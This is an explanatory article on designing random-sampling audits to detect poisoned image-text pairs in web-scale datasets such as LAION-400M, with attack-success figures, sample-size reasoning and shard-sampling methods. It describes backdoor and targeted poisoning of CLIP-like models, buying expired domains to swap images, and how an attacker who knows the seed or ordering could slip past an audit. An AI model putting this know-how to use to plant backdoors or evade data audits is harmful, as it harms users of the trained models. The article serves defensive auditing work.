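# Statistical sampling for finding poisoned examples in large image-text training datasets

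## Image-text datasets, poisoned pairs and the task of the auditor

An image-text dataset consists of *pairs*, each made up of an image and text that describes it or appeared beside it on a web page. Developers train models on hundreds of millions or billions of these pairs so that the models can relate pictures to language. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes web-scale datasets as the basis of many current systems, including text-guided image generators. Nobody checks every pair before training, so an attacker can try to make a model misbehave by adding altered pairs to the dataset. To find out whether this has happened, an auditor has to inspect a sample and use it to draw conclusions about the whole dataset.

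### From web page to dataset

Most large public image-text datasets are tables. Each row holds an image's web address, its caption and metadata such as its height and width, while the image itself stays on the website that hosts it. The caption is usually the alt-text, which is text in the page's HTML that stands in for the image when it cannot be shown, such as when a screen reader reads the page aloud.

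Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe a typical way to build such a dataset. They took web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and downloaded every image that had alt-text. They dropped captions under five characters, images under 5 KB and duplicates, then used an existing model to discard pairs whose image and caption did not seem to match. They published mainly the table, along with a tool that can fetch 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, scaled this up. Their matching filter alone removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

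Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) introduced CommonPool, the successor to these sets, in *DataComp*. They started with about 88 billion pairs of image addresses and captions, tried to download some 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. They then removed explicit or unsafe content and images that overlapped with test sets, and randomly cut the rest down to 12.8 billion. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that anyone using CommonPool must scrape the web again to get the images, and that the picture at an address can change in the meantime.

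Even the smaller datasets lack human review. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes a fully automatic pipeline for a dataset of only about 3.3 million pairs. The last column below shows why, assuming that a reviewer spends five seconds on each pair and works 1,800 hours a year.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source | Person-years to look at every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M (training part) | 3,318,333 | Google | 2.6 |
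| LAION-400M | 413 million | Schuhmann and colleagues | 320 |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | Schuhmann and colleagues | 4,500 |
| DataComp CommonPool | 12.8 billion | Gadre and colleagues | 9,900 |

A determined team could just about check every pair in Conceptual Captions, but not in the other datasets. Datasets also keep growing. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced WebLI-100B, which has 100 billion pairs.

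### How a model learns from pairs

The best-known model trained this way is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million pairs, a dataset OpenAI never released.

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, and training adjusts both networks until an image and its own caption get similar lists. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

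Each training step works on a batch of 32,768 pairs. The program computes the similarity of every image in the batch to every caption, about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. For each image, it converts the similarities into probabilities over all the captions and computes a penalty that grows as the probability of the true caption shrinks. It then does the same for each caption over all the images. Small adjustments to both networks reduce the penalty by making real pairs more similar and mismatched pairs less similar, which is why the method is called "contrastive". Radford and colleagues went through their whole dataset 32 times, so they trained the model on every pair, good or bad, 32 times.

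The finished model can sort images into categories it was not specifically trained on. A user writes "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model picks whichever sentence lies closer to the image. On ImageNet, a standard classification test, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network had learned from. CLIP learns from captions instead of the hand-made labels used to train older classifiers, and anyone who runs a website can write a caption.

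### Poison and noise

A *poisoned pair* is an image-text pair that somebody altered or inserted to make a model trained on it misbehave. For example, someone who wants a model to confuse lighthouses with teapots might add a photo of a lighthouse with the caption "a blue teapot".

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sort poisoning by what the attacker is after. Some attacks degrade a model across the board, and ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal those. Two other kinds are harder to notice:

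- *Targeted poisoning* makes a model misread one particular input, or a small number of them. The model might take one specific photograph of one lighthouse for a teapot and get every other lighthouse right.
- A *backdoor* is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen output whenever a *trigger* appears in the input. If the trigger is a small white square, then a photo of a dog or a bridge comes out as "teapot" when it carries the square, and as a dog or a bridge when it does not.

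*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first study of backdoor and targeted poisoning attacks on CLIP-like models. The backdoor attack worked with as few as 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, and the targeted attack with as few as three. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on the ordinary test. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the training data were sound, which is a major reason to inspect the data directly.

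An auditor inspecting web data will immediately find many bad examples that nobody planted. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists boilerplate alt-text, spam, duplicates and images that do not match their text. Radford and colleagues found that many photos in YFCC100M, a set of 100 million images, had camera filenames such as "20160716_113957.JPG" as titles. Keeping only the images with natural English text reduced that set to 15 million. Other rows in web data point to images that no longer exist.

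Poisoned pairs differ from this noise because they all push a model in the same direction. Captions that are wrong by accident push it in many directions, and with enough data the errors mostly cancel out. *From Pixels to Prompts* makes roughly this point about ALIGN, a model that did well on hundreds of millions of noisy pairs because the corpus was large enough to compensate.

The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, because a single pair rarely reveals whether someone altered it on purpose. An inspector who finds one picture of a lighthouse captioned as a teapot cannot tell whether the cause was an attack or a mistake in a web template. Ten such pairs with the same odd square in the corner would be much stronger evidence of an attack, though still not conclusive. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*,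 found a backdoor in Conceptual Captions that they describe as unintentional, and a popular open-source model had learned it. Under the definition above, the pairs that caused it are not poisoned, although their effect on a model is the same. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result by Khaddaj and others that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. An auditor should decide how to count such cases before sampling begins, so that the findings do not influence the counting rule.

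### The auditor's problem

Let *N* be the number of pairs in the dataset, *D* the number of poisoned pairs among them, and *n* the number of pairs the auditor draws and inspects. The *poisoning rate* is *D* divided by *N*. The auditor knows *N*, chooses *n*, and does not know *D*. The running example is a dataset of 400 million pairs, about the size of CLIP's training set and of LAION-400M. If its poisoning rate is 0.01%, *D* is 40,000.

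Border inspectors who look for pests in shipments of fruit face the same problem, and the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) has a standard for it. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) requires the inspector to fix a "level of detection" in advance, meaning the lowest share of infested units that the inspection is meant to catch. The equivalent for a dataset is the *design number*, the smallest *D* that the audit is built to find. The *detection probability* is then the chance that the audit finds at least one poisoned pair when *D* equals the design number. With a design number of 40,000, a simple random sample of 30,000 pairs from the example dataset has a detection probability of 95%, provided that the inspector recognises every poisoned pair on sight. (That proviso is generous. IPPC warns that inspectors should not in general assume it for pests.)

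What the auditor should do with the sample depends on the aim, and there are three that people easily run together.

*Finding at least one poisoned pair* is the least demanding task, because the auditor can stop after one confirmed case. The sample need not even be random. The IPPC accepts selective sampling, where the inspector deliberately picks suspicious boxes, when the sole purpose is to raise the chance of finding a pest. But if the search finds nothing, a hand-picked sample supports no statistical statement about the rest of the dataset.

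*Estimating how many there are* takes far more data. Hong and colleagues did this in their privacy audit of CommonPool, estimating that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés and that the face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million real faces. In the example dataset, a sample of 30,000 is large enough for discovery but nearly useless for counting, because it would contain only three of the 40,000 poisoned pairs on average. Each one found adds about 13,000 to the estimate, and the sample could easily contain one or five, which would put the estimate at 13,000 or 67,000. To estimate *D* to within about 20%, the auditor would want around 100 poisoned pairs in the sample, and so would have to inspect about a million pairs.

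*Deciding whether to accept the data* requires a rule, fixed beforehand, for judging the dataset from the sample. The usual rule sets an *acceptance number*, the largest number of poisoned pairs in the sample at which the auditor still accepts the dataset. The rule can fail by accepting bad data or by rejecting data that is good enough, so someone has to decide how much poison is tolerable and how serious each mistake is. An acceptance number of zero is not the same as zero tolerance for poison in the dataset. The IPPC makes this distinction for pests, because a sample with no pests can still come from an infested shipment.

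The tolerable amount can be extremely small. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, or 0.000017% of the dataset. This was illegal content rather than poison, but LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, immediately withdrew the entire dataset and did not release a cleaned version until the following August (LAION, 2024). A random sample of 30,000 pairs would have had about a 0.5% chance of containing any of those links.

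### What "95% confidence" means

When an auditor inspects the 30,000 pairs, finds nothing and reports "95% confidence", the 95% refers to the procedure. The IPPC defines confidence level as the probability that an inspection will detect a consignment whose infestation exceeds the level of detection. If auditors ran this procedure on many datasets that each held 40,000 poisoned pairs, they would find at least one poisoned pair in about 95 of every 100 datasets and none in about five.

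The 95% detection probability differs from the probability that a dataset is clean after passing the audit, which also depends on how common poisoning is. Suppose 1,000 datasets are audited, of which 100 hold exactly 40,000 poisoned pairs and 900 hold none, and the inspector raises no false alarms. The audit catches about 95 of the poisoned datasets and passes the other five along with the 900 clean ones, so a dataset that passes has a 99.4% probability of being clean. If instead 900 are poisoned and 100 are clean, the audit catches about 855 and passes 45 poisoned datasets along with the 100 clean ones, and the probability falls to 69%. Only the initial share of poisoned datasets differs between the two cases, and the sample contains very little information about that share.

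The figure also doesn't measure the share of poisoned pairs that the auditor found. On average, the sample contains three of the 40,000 poisoned pairs, and removing those three would leave the dataset almost unchanged.

The 95% also does not carry over to smaller amounts of poison. If the dataset holds 400 poisoned pairs instead of 40,000, the same sample has about a 3% chance of including one, so the auditor should expect to find none whether or not those 400 pairs are there. "95% confidence" is therefore close to meaningless without the design number beside it. A defensible version would read: "We inspected a simple random sample of 30,000 pairs and found no poisoned pair; had there been 40,000 or more in the dataset, we would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one, assuming that we recognise poisoned pairs when we see them."

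## How few poisoned pairs are enough to change a model

A sampling plan should be designed to detect the smallest amount of poison that would do real harm. To find that amount, researchers put a known number of poisoned pairs into a dataset, train a model on it and measure how often the attack works. For a backdoor, the success rate is the share of test images carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. For targeted poisoning, it is the share of attempts in which the model gives one chosen image the wrong label the attacker wanted. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use between one and fifteen million pairs, and applying their results to a dataset of 400 million pairs takes some guesswork.

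### Experiments on small datasets

Earlier backdoor attacks on classifiers trained with hand-made labels had to poison about 1% of the training data on average, which would be four million pairs in a dataset the size of CLIP's. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 pairs, or 0.01% of their data, and their backdoor worked about half the time. Their targeted poisoning succeeded in 40% of attempts with three pairs. They trained 32 models for each backdoor setting, which took roughly 10,000 GPU-hours in all. The amount of computing required probably explains why so few groups have tried anything similar on larger datasets.

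The result also depended on model size. The backdoor never worked in a network with 1 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It worked in some runs at 5 million parameters and in every run at 30 million.

Huang and colleagues repeated the attack in 2025 with more kinds of trigger and two image encoders, the half of CLIP that processes pictures. They used ResNet-50, as Carlini and Terzis had, and the newer ViT-B-16. Many links in Conceptual Captions had stopped working by then, so they could download only 2.3 million pairs, 0.01% of which is about 230. They chose the poisoning rates below with a coarse search for the lowest rate that still gave a high success rate.

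| Attack | Poisoned pairs (share of data) | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small black-and-white patch | 230 (0.01%) | 100% | – |
| The same patch | 2,300 (0.1%) | – | 99.8% |
| The same patch, only on images whose captions already name the target | 1,600 (0.07%) | 95% | 19% |
| Photo filter | 2,300 (0.1%) | 79% | 41% |
| Slight distortion of the image | 2,300 (0.1%) | 84% | 12% |
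| Faint overlay of a second picture | 2,300 (0.1%) | 76% | 96% |
| Repeating pattern | 2,300 (0.1%) | 67% | 83% |
| Trigger made by an image generator | 2,300 (0.1%) | 98% | 13% |
| Targeted poisoning (no trigger) | 230 (0.01%) | 100% | 100% |

On ResNet-50, the patch worked every time with fewer pairs than Carlini and Terzis had used to reach a 50% success rate. The two groups trained with different settings, which may explain the difference. Most of the other triggers needed seven to ten times as many pairs, and several that worked well on ResNet-50 mostly failed on ViT-B-16.

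Those failures are little reassurance to an auditor, because an attacker can choose the trigger that needs the fewest pairs, and the auditor of a public dataset doesn't know which models other people will train on it.

Attacks that poison captions need similar numbers of pairs. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on a million pairs, adding a trigger phrase to some captions so that any search containing the phrase would return pictures the attacker had chosen. With data from Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs were enough to put such a picture among the top five results more than 80% of the time. With noisier data from YFCC, the attack required 75 to 250. They also tried targeted poisoning, where success levelled off at 35 pairs per chosen image on both datasets.

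Huang and colleagues traced the accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions to near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, which appear 798 times with the same caption and make up about 0.03% of the data. When they reconstructed the trigger and added it to ordinary test images, it fooled their model 92% of the time.

### A thousand images in LAION-400M

Only one of these experiments comes close to the running example in size. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They left every caption unchanged because an attacker who takes over a website can change its images but not the captions that LAION has already published. They then trained a CLIP-like model on the altered dataset.

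The poisoning succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model give a particular image a wrong label from ImageNet. It succeeded more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, classify a particular image as unsafe for work.

This is strong evidence that 1,000 poisoned images among 400 million can change a model. It is weaker evidence about the minimum number needed, because they trained only one model and reported no results for fewer poisoned images. Both aims were forms of targeted poisoning, so the experiment doesn't show how many pairs a backdoor would need at this scale.

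### Counts and percentages

If a backdoor takes 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million in the small experiments, it should take 40,000 in 400 million if the share of poisoned data matters, whereas 300 should still be enough if the number matters. The LAION-400M result fits both possibilities, because its rate of 0.00025% is only two and a half times the 0.0001% at which Carlini and Terzis got targeted poisoning to work.

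The best evidence comes from language models, which learn from text documents instead of image-text pairs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

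The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was about as effective on both, despite the more than twentyfold difference in poisoning rate.

Model size and dataset size grew together, and because larger models can learn from fewer examples, this might have cancelled out a real dilution effect. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by also training their two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, with similar results. In a separate experiment on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, they kept the model the same and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

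The finding has limits even for text. Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and more complex behaviour might take more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not show that their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

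Some kinds of harm depend on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the drop in a language model's general performance as the poisoned share of its training data grows. The drop is roughly proportional to that share raised to a power that varies with the model's size and how long it has trained. An auditor could sensibly design a sample to detect a given percentage of this kind of poisoning, but has less need to sample for it because ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal it.

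If *D* of the *N* pairs in a dataset are poisoned, a random sample of *n* pairs contains *n* × *D* / *N* poisoned pairs on average. If *D* is a fixed percentage of *N*, this average doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so the same sample size works equally well for 4 million pairs or 4 billion. If *D* is a fixed number, the average shrinks as the dataset grows, and an auditor has to enlarge the sample in proportion.

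At a rate of 0.01%, one pair in 10,000 is poisoned, whatever the dataset's size. If the number of poisoned pairs is instead fixed at 250, the rate is one in 13,000 in Conceptual Captions, one in 1.6 million in the running example and one in 51 million in CommonPool. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger dataset also makes the attacker's job easier, because it draws on more places where somebody could plant material.

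### Whether images behave like text

Souly and colleagues showed that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to change a model, but only for text. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) presents this as a general finding about data poisoning, though its evidence is the same experiment on language models.

There is also no obvious way to convert 250 documents into a number of pairs. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and each model trained on them once. A pair holds far less text, and CLIP-style training usually repeats the whole dataset about 30 times.

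The closest equivalent for image-text models is an older experiment by Carlini and Terzis. They kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset size from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The backdoor stayed about equally strong, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor held up in datasets of up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million.

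So the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their rate, but too few could still be diluted, and the number needed for full strength rose at least a little within this range. The dataset in the running example is more than 130 times larger than the largest one tested, so the number needed could easily keep rising between those sizes.

Other image-text results also suggest that the number of poisoned pairs matters, not just the poisoning rate, but they don't settle the question. Yao and colleagues varied the size of their dataset at a fixed poisoning rate, so the number of poisoned pairs grew with it. Attack success climbed quickly and then levelled off, whereas it should have stayed flat if only the poisoning rate mattered. This doesn't show that a fixed number of poisoned pairs keeps working as clean data are added. Huang and colleagues got the patch trigger to work at 0.01% on two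 other datasets as well, but they also let the number of poisoned pairs grow with the data.

When Carlini and Terzis tried targeted poisoning on 15 million pairs from YFCC, attacks with 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Attacks with three poisoned pairs in 3 million, the same proportion, succeeded twice as often. Taken at face value, this means that the number of poisoned pairs needed grew faster than the dataset, which fits neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction well. Noise in the data may be the reason, as Yao and colleagues suggest for their own YFCC results. LAION-400M is noisy too, which might raise the number an attacker needs there.

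Recent studies of image generators report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), poisoning 1% of the data gave a success rate of 90–91% on ImageNet with two versions of Stable Diffusion. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the same percentage gave 64% with one version and 98% with the other. *TooBad* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded 68% of the time with 0.2% of the data poisoned, a rate at which older methods failed completely. In a dataset of 400 million pairs, 0.2% would be 800,000 pairs, but these experiments don't show whether an attacker would need that many. Nobody appears to have published a test like Souly and colleagues', which keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed as the dataset grows, for image-text models at full scale or for text-to-image training.

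### Three design numbers for the running example

The running example uses three design numbers, all for *N* = 400 million pairs.

| Design number | Poisoning rate | One poisoned pair in every | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | Backdoor rate of Carlini and Terzis on 3 million pairs, scaled up |
| 1,000 | 0.00025% | 400,000 | Test by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M |
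| 250 | 0.0000625% | 1.6 million | Count found by Souly and colleagues for text |

An audit designed to find 250 poisoned pairs will find 1,000 or 40,000 even more reliably, so the only reason to choose a larger design number is to check a smaller sample. The auditor needs a sample about 40 times as large for a design number of 1,000 as for one of 40,000, and about 160 times as large for 250.

A design number of 40,000 makes sense for a small first check. It would catch bulk contamination, and it suits triggers that need many poisoned pairs to work. An attacker could also realistically plant that many. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 spent on expired web domains would have given someone control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pairs. But an attacker may need far fewer, so an audit at this level gives little evidence about whether a careful attacker has poisoned the dataset.

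For most audits of a dataset this size, 1,000 poisoned pairs is the best default, because it is the only one of the three amounts that anybody has tested at this scale. That many are known to harm a model, but fewer might also be enough.

The reason to assume that 250 poisoned pairs are enough is mainly caution. Small image-text experiments have repeatedly found similar numbers, but none of them used anywhere near 400 million pairs. An auditor might still choose 250 when a single hidden backdoor would do serious harm, for example in a model that screens images for illegal content.

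Even fewer than 250 poisoned pairs can do harm, since targeted poisoning has worked with 35 and sometimes with three. Random sampling is of little use against so few. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three poisoned pairs, the auditor would have to inspect about 63% of the dataset, or some 250 million pairs. At that point it makes more sense to run an automated detector over the whole dataset.

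## Drawing a random sample from a dataset of web links

To use a sample-size formula, an auditor must know *N*, the number of pairs, and be able to draw each pair with a known probability. This is harder with a dataset of web links than with boxes of fruit in a warehouse, because the images behind the links change while the table of links stays the same. Before using the formula, the auditor has to decide which pairs the result should describe and get a list of exactly those pairs, called the *sampling frame*.

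### One name, three populations

"LAION-400M" can refer to the published list of image URLs and captions, the images those URLs return today, or the files that one developer downloaded, filtered and used to train a model. Only the last, the training copy, affects the model.

Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain in March, serves altered images from it until June and then restores the originals. Every copy downloaded during that time is poisoned. The index never changed, and an auditor who follows the links in July will find nothing wrong.

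Outsiders often can't tell how much the training copy differs from the index. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) used pairs from LAION-5B as known training data for Stable Diffusion, but could not guarantee that the model had trained on all of them. About 10% of the links were already dead.

Developers also filter what they download. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a large crawl of DataComp links. By April 2026 the team had tried 371.8 million links and downloaded 76.1% of the images, but only 39.6% were usable, mainly because the team excluded images with a side shorter than 256 pixels. A random sample from the index would consist mostly of pairs missing from the team's copy.

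### How linked images change

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset was hosted on expired domains, which anyone can buy. They looked up each domain four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and counted it as expired if none of the lookups found a record. They also worked out how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar. The counts below are their percentages multiplied by the size of each dataset.

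| Dataset | Images on expired domains | Images controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.71% (2.9 million) | at least 0.05% (200,000) |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 1.04% (34,000) | at least 0.08% (2,600) |
| Conceptual 12M | 1.19% (140,000) | at least 0.12% (14,000) |
| COYO-700M | 1.51% (11 million) | at least 0.10% (750,000) |
| LAION-2B-en | 0.29% (6.7 million) | at least 0.01% (230,000) |

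For LAION-400M, $1,000 would have bought five times the largest design number in the running example. New datasets are vulnerable too. The $1,000 figure for COYO-700M is from the day of its release, and some domains had already lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect the data.

Ordinary changes are far more common than expired domains. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M as released in November 2021 with their own later downloads, and found that 175 million images (43% of the dataset) had changed by April 2022 and 183 million (45%) by August. Nobody had saved the original files, so they compared the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for each image and counted any similarity below 0.99 as a change. They found no sign of an attack, and because the threshold is strict, resizing or recompression may account for many of the changes.

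Many other images have disappeared. CommonPool's curators had downloaded every image in it, but when Hong and colleagues tried a random subset of 12.8 million links in April 2025, 21.4% failed. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used the same subset and retrieved 9.8 million images, a failure rate of about 23%, so the two groups ended up with different data.

A working link may also return the wrong picture. In Conceptual Captions, Huang and colleagues found original captions paired with placeholder images containing the text "this image is no longer available".

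A link can also return different content to different visitors. In 19% of the failures that Hong and colleagues recorded, the server refused access, yet some of those images loaded normally when they opened the links by hand. A server that can recognise and refuse a download program could also send it a different image from the one a person sees. This is a good reason to inspect the downloaded file instead of the live link.

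### What a hash check can verify

A *cryptographic hash* such as SHA-256 is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, a developer can compute the hash of each downloaded file and discard those that don't match.

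Checking the hash of every file makes it unnecessary to sample for swapped images. If someone replaced 1,000 images in the running example, the hash check would catch all of them, while a random sample of 30,000 pairs would include none of them about 93% of the time.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, several datasets, including LAION-400M and both Conceptual Captions sets, began to offer SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. The option matters because people tend to ignore hashes they have to check themselves. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but almost none of the download scripts in circulation checked them.

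The main drawback of a hash check is that it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched files saved in 2018. A developer who enforced the check would lose about two thirds of the dataset.

*Perceptual hashes*, which COYO-700M includes, are similar for images that look alike, so a resized photo still passes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes are useful for spotting accidental changes but offer little protection against deliberate ones.

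A matching cryptographic hash proves that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the image was clean then. The original files of LAION-400M are gone, so its hashes presumably come from a later download and would match any image swapped before that download. An image hash also doesn't cover the caption, and a dishonest maintainer could publish hashes of poisoned files. The auditor still needs a sample to look for poison that was there from the start.

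### Drawing the sample

The auditor should first store the copy of the images and captions used for training where nobody can alter it, and record a hash of every file so that any later change can be detected. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) argues for archiving images in general, because open web links would need regular monitoring to be comparably stable. If the developer later downloads the images again, the audit does not cover the new copy.

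The next step is to list every pair that training will use, after all filtering and removal of duplicates. Election auditors have a close equivalent, the ballot manifest, which records how many paper ballots each container holds. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) describe how to use a manifest to draw a random sample. The auditor puts the containers in a fixed order, numbers the ballots consecutively across them, and uses the manifest to find the ballot matching each random number.

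Large datasets are split into *shards*, files that each hold thousands of pairs, and an auditor can use them to locate a pair by its number. If every shard holds 10,000 pairs, pair number 123,456,789 is the 6,789th pair in the 12,346th shard. Real shards vary in size because some downloads fail, so the auditor should count the pairs in each one. If a shard holds more pairs than its recorded count, the extra pairs can never enter the sample.

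The auditor should choose the *seed*, the starting number that determines a random-number generator's output, only after freezing the list of pairs. Anyone who knows the seed, the program and the list can work out which pairs the auditor will inspect. A supplier who learned the seed before the freeze could put poisoned pairs everywhere else, and the detection probability would be zero at any sample size. Rolling dice to choose the seed after the freeze prevents this. The auditor should keep the seed from suppliers until the sample is complete, then publish it so that others can repeat the draw, and use a new seed for the next audit.

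An attacker with some control over the data could also avoid a ready-made random subset, because anyone can look up which pairs are in it. Hong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used one such subset, CommonPool's official small version. This was a reasonable choice for studying privacy and consent, where nobody was trying to evade the audit.

The random numbers should come from an ordinary generator, even if an AI agent runs the audit. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that language models cannot reliably sample even from simple distributions on their own, and that they pick certain numbers, such as 42, too often.

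### Draws that nobody can read

Some of the drawn pairs will be unreadable. *Theia* (2026), which describes rebuilding a dataset of disaster photos from links, mentions partial downloads and error pages disguised as images. In an audit, a caption is also unreadable if none of the inspectors knows its language.

The downloader in *Theia* replaces each permanently failed link with a new one until it has 100,000 intact images. This makes sense for building a dataset but not for auditing one, because it assumes that unreadable pairs are as likely to be poisoned as the readable pairs that replace them. There is little reason to believe that. Of the 2.7 million failed links in the study by Hong and colleagues, 1.5 million belonged to websites from which they could not download a single image. Pairs therefore tend to go missing a whole site at a time, and an attacker who buys a domain also gains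 control of a whole site.

Suppose an auditor has only the index of the running example, draws 30,000 pairs and finds that 21.4% of them, or 6,420, are missing. If the dataset contains 40,000 poisoned pairs, the chance of finding at least one depends heavily on where they are:

| Location of the 40,000 poisoned pairs | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| All among the readable pairs | 95% |
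| Spread evenly over readable and missing pairs | 91% |
| All among the missing pairs | 0% |

The safe approach is to record every unreadable draw and count it as poisoned. Bañuelos and Stark proved that the equivalent rule is valid for election audits, where a ballot that can't be found is treated as the worst possible ballot for the reported winner. The same reasoning applies to datasets. If every unreadable slot were filled with a poisoned pair, the draw would be a valid random sample of the resulting dataset. That dataset is at least as bad as the real one, so if it passes, the real one should pass too. *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for voting at remote locations, uses the same rule for ballots that are delayed or lost in the mail.

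Bañuelos and Stark were surprised that the auditor has to assume the worst about a missing item only if the draw selects it. The auditor doesn't need to know how many items are missing, as long as there is an upper limit on the total number of items. If the training log shows 400 million pairs and the list has only 399 million, the auditor draws numbers up to 400 million and counts any number beyond the end of the list as poisoned. About 75 of 30,000 draws would fall in the gap, so it would be better to repair the list first.

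In the example with 6,420 missing pairs, the dataset fails under any sensible acceptance number. The auditor can then try to get the training copy or limit the conclusion to the readable part of the dataset.

Finding even five unreadable pairs in a sample of 30,000 suggests that the whole dataset has about 67,000, which is more than the largest design number. Deleting only those five would achieve little. It is better to run a program over the entire copy before the freeze, remove every file that won't open, and make the list from what remains.

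### Simple random and systematic samples from shards

In a simple random sample, every possible set of *n* pairs is equally likely to be drawn. If the running example has 40,000 shards of 10,000 pairs each, 30,000 random draws will fall in about 21,000 different shards, so the auditor has to open more than half the files.

A systematic sample takes pairs at a fixed interval after a random start. Here the interval is 400 million divided by 30,000, or about 13,333. The auditor picks a random number from 1 to 13,333, then takes the pair at that position and every 13,333rd pair after it. Each pair still has the same chance of selection, and the sample is spread evenly over the dataset.

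Reading three whole shards, chosen at random, also gives 30,000 pairs and is much less work. Whether it is any good depends on the order of the pairs, as the chances of finding at least one of 40,000 poisoned pairs show:

| Method | Shards opened | Poison scattered at random | Poison fills four neighbouring shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 21,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Every 13,333rd pair | about 30,000 | 95% | 100% |
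| Three whole shards | 3 | 95% | 0.03% |

A whole shard is nearly as good as a random sample if the dataset was shuffled after the last pair was added. Carlini and colleagues describe the order of links in the Conceptual 12M index as random. An auditor can test whether another dataset was shuffled by counting how often neighbouring pairs come from the same domain. In a shuffled list, that should happen about as often as for two pairs drawn at random.

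Sampling whole shards is a poor choice when the data are sorted by website, crawl date or supplier, because related pairs are then stored together. It is also risky when a supplier delivers finished shards, even if the domains look well mixed, because the supplier decides which pairs go in each shard.

Systematic sampling works well on sorted data because it can't skip over a long run of poisoned pairs. However, it can miss poisoned pairs that are evenly spaced. If 30,000 poisoned pairs sat exactly 13,333 places apart, the sample would contain either all of them or none, and the chance of finding any would be 1 in 13,333. This spacing is unlikely to occur by accident, but someone who controls the order and knows the sampling interval could arrange it. A simple random sample doesn't have this problem, so it is the better default when the auditor can open the files.

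### Pairs that training repeats

CLIP-style training normally repeats every image-text pair equally often, which doesn't affect the sampling because the poisoned share of the examples used in training stays the same.

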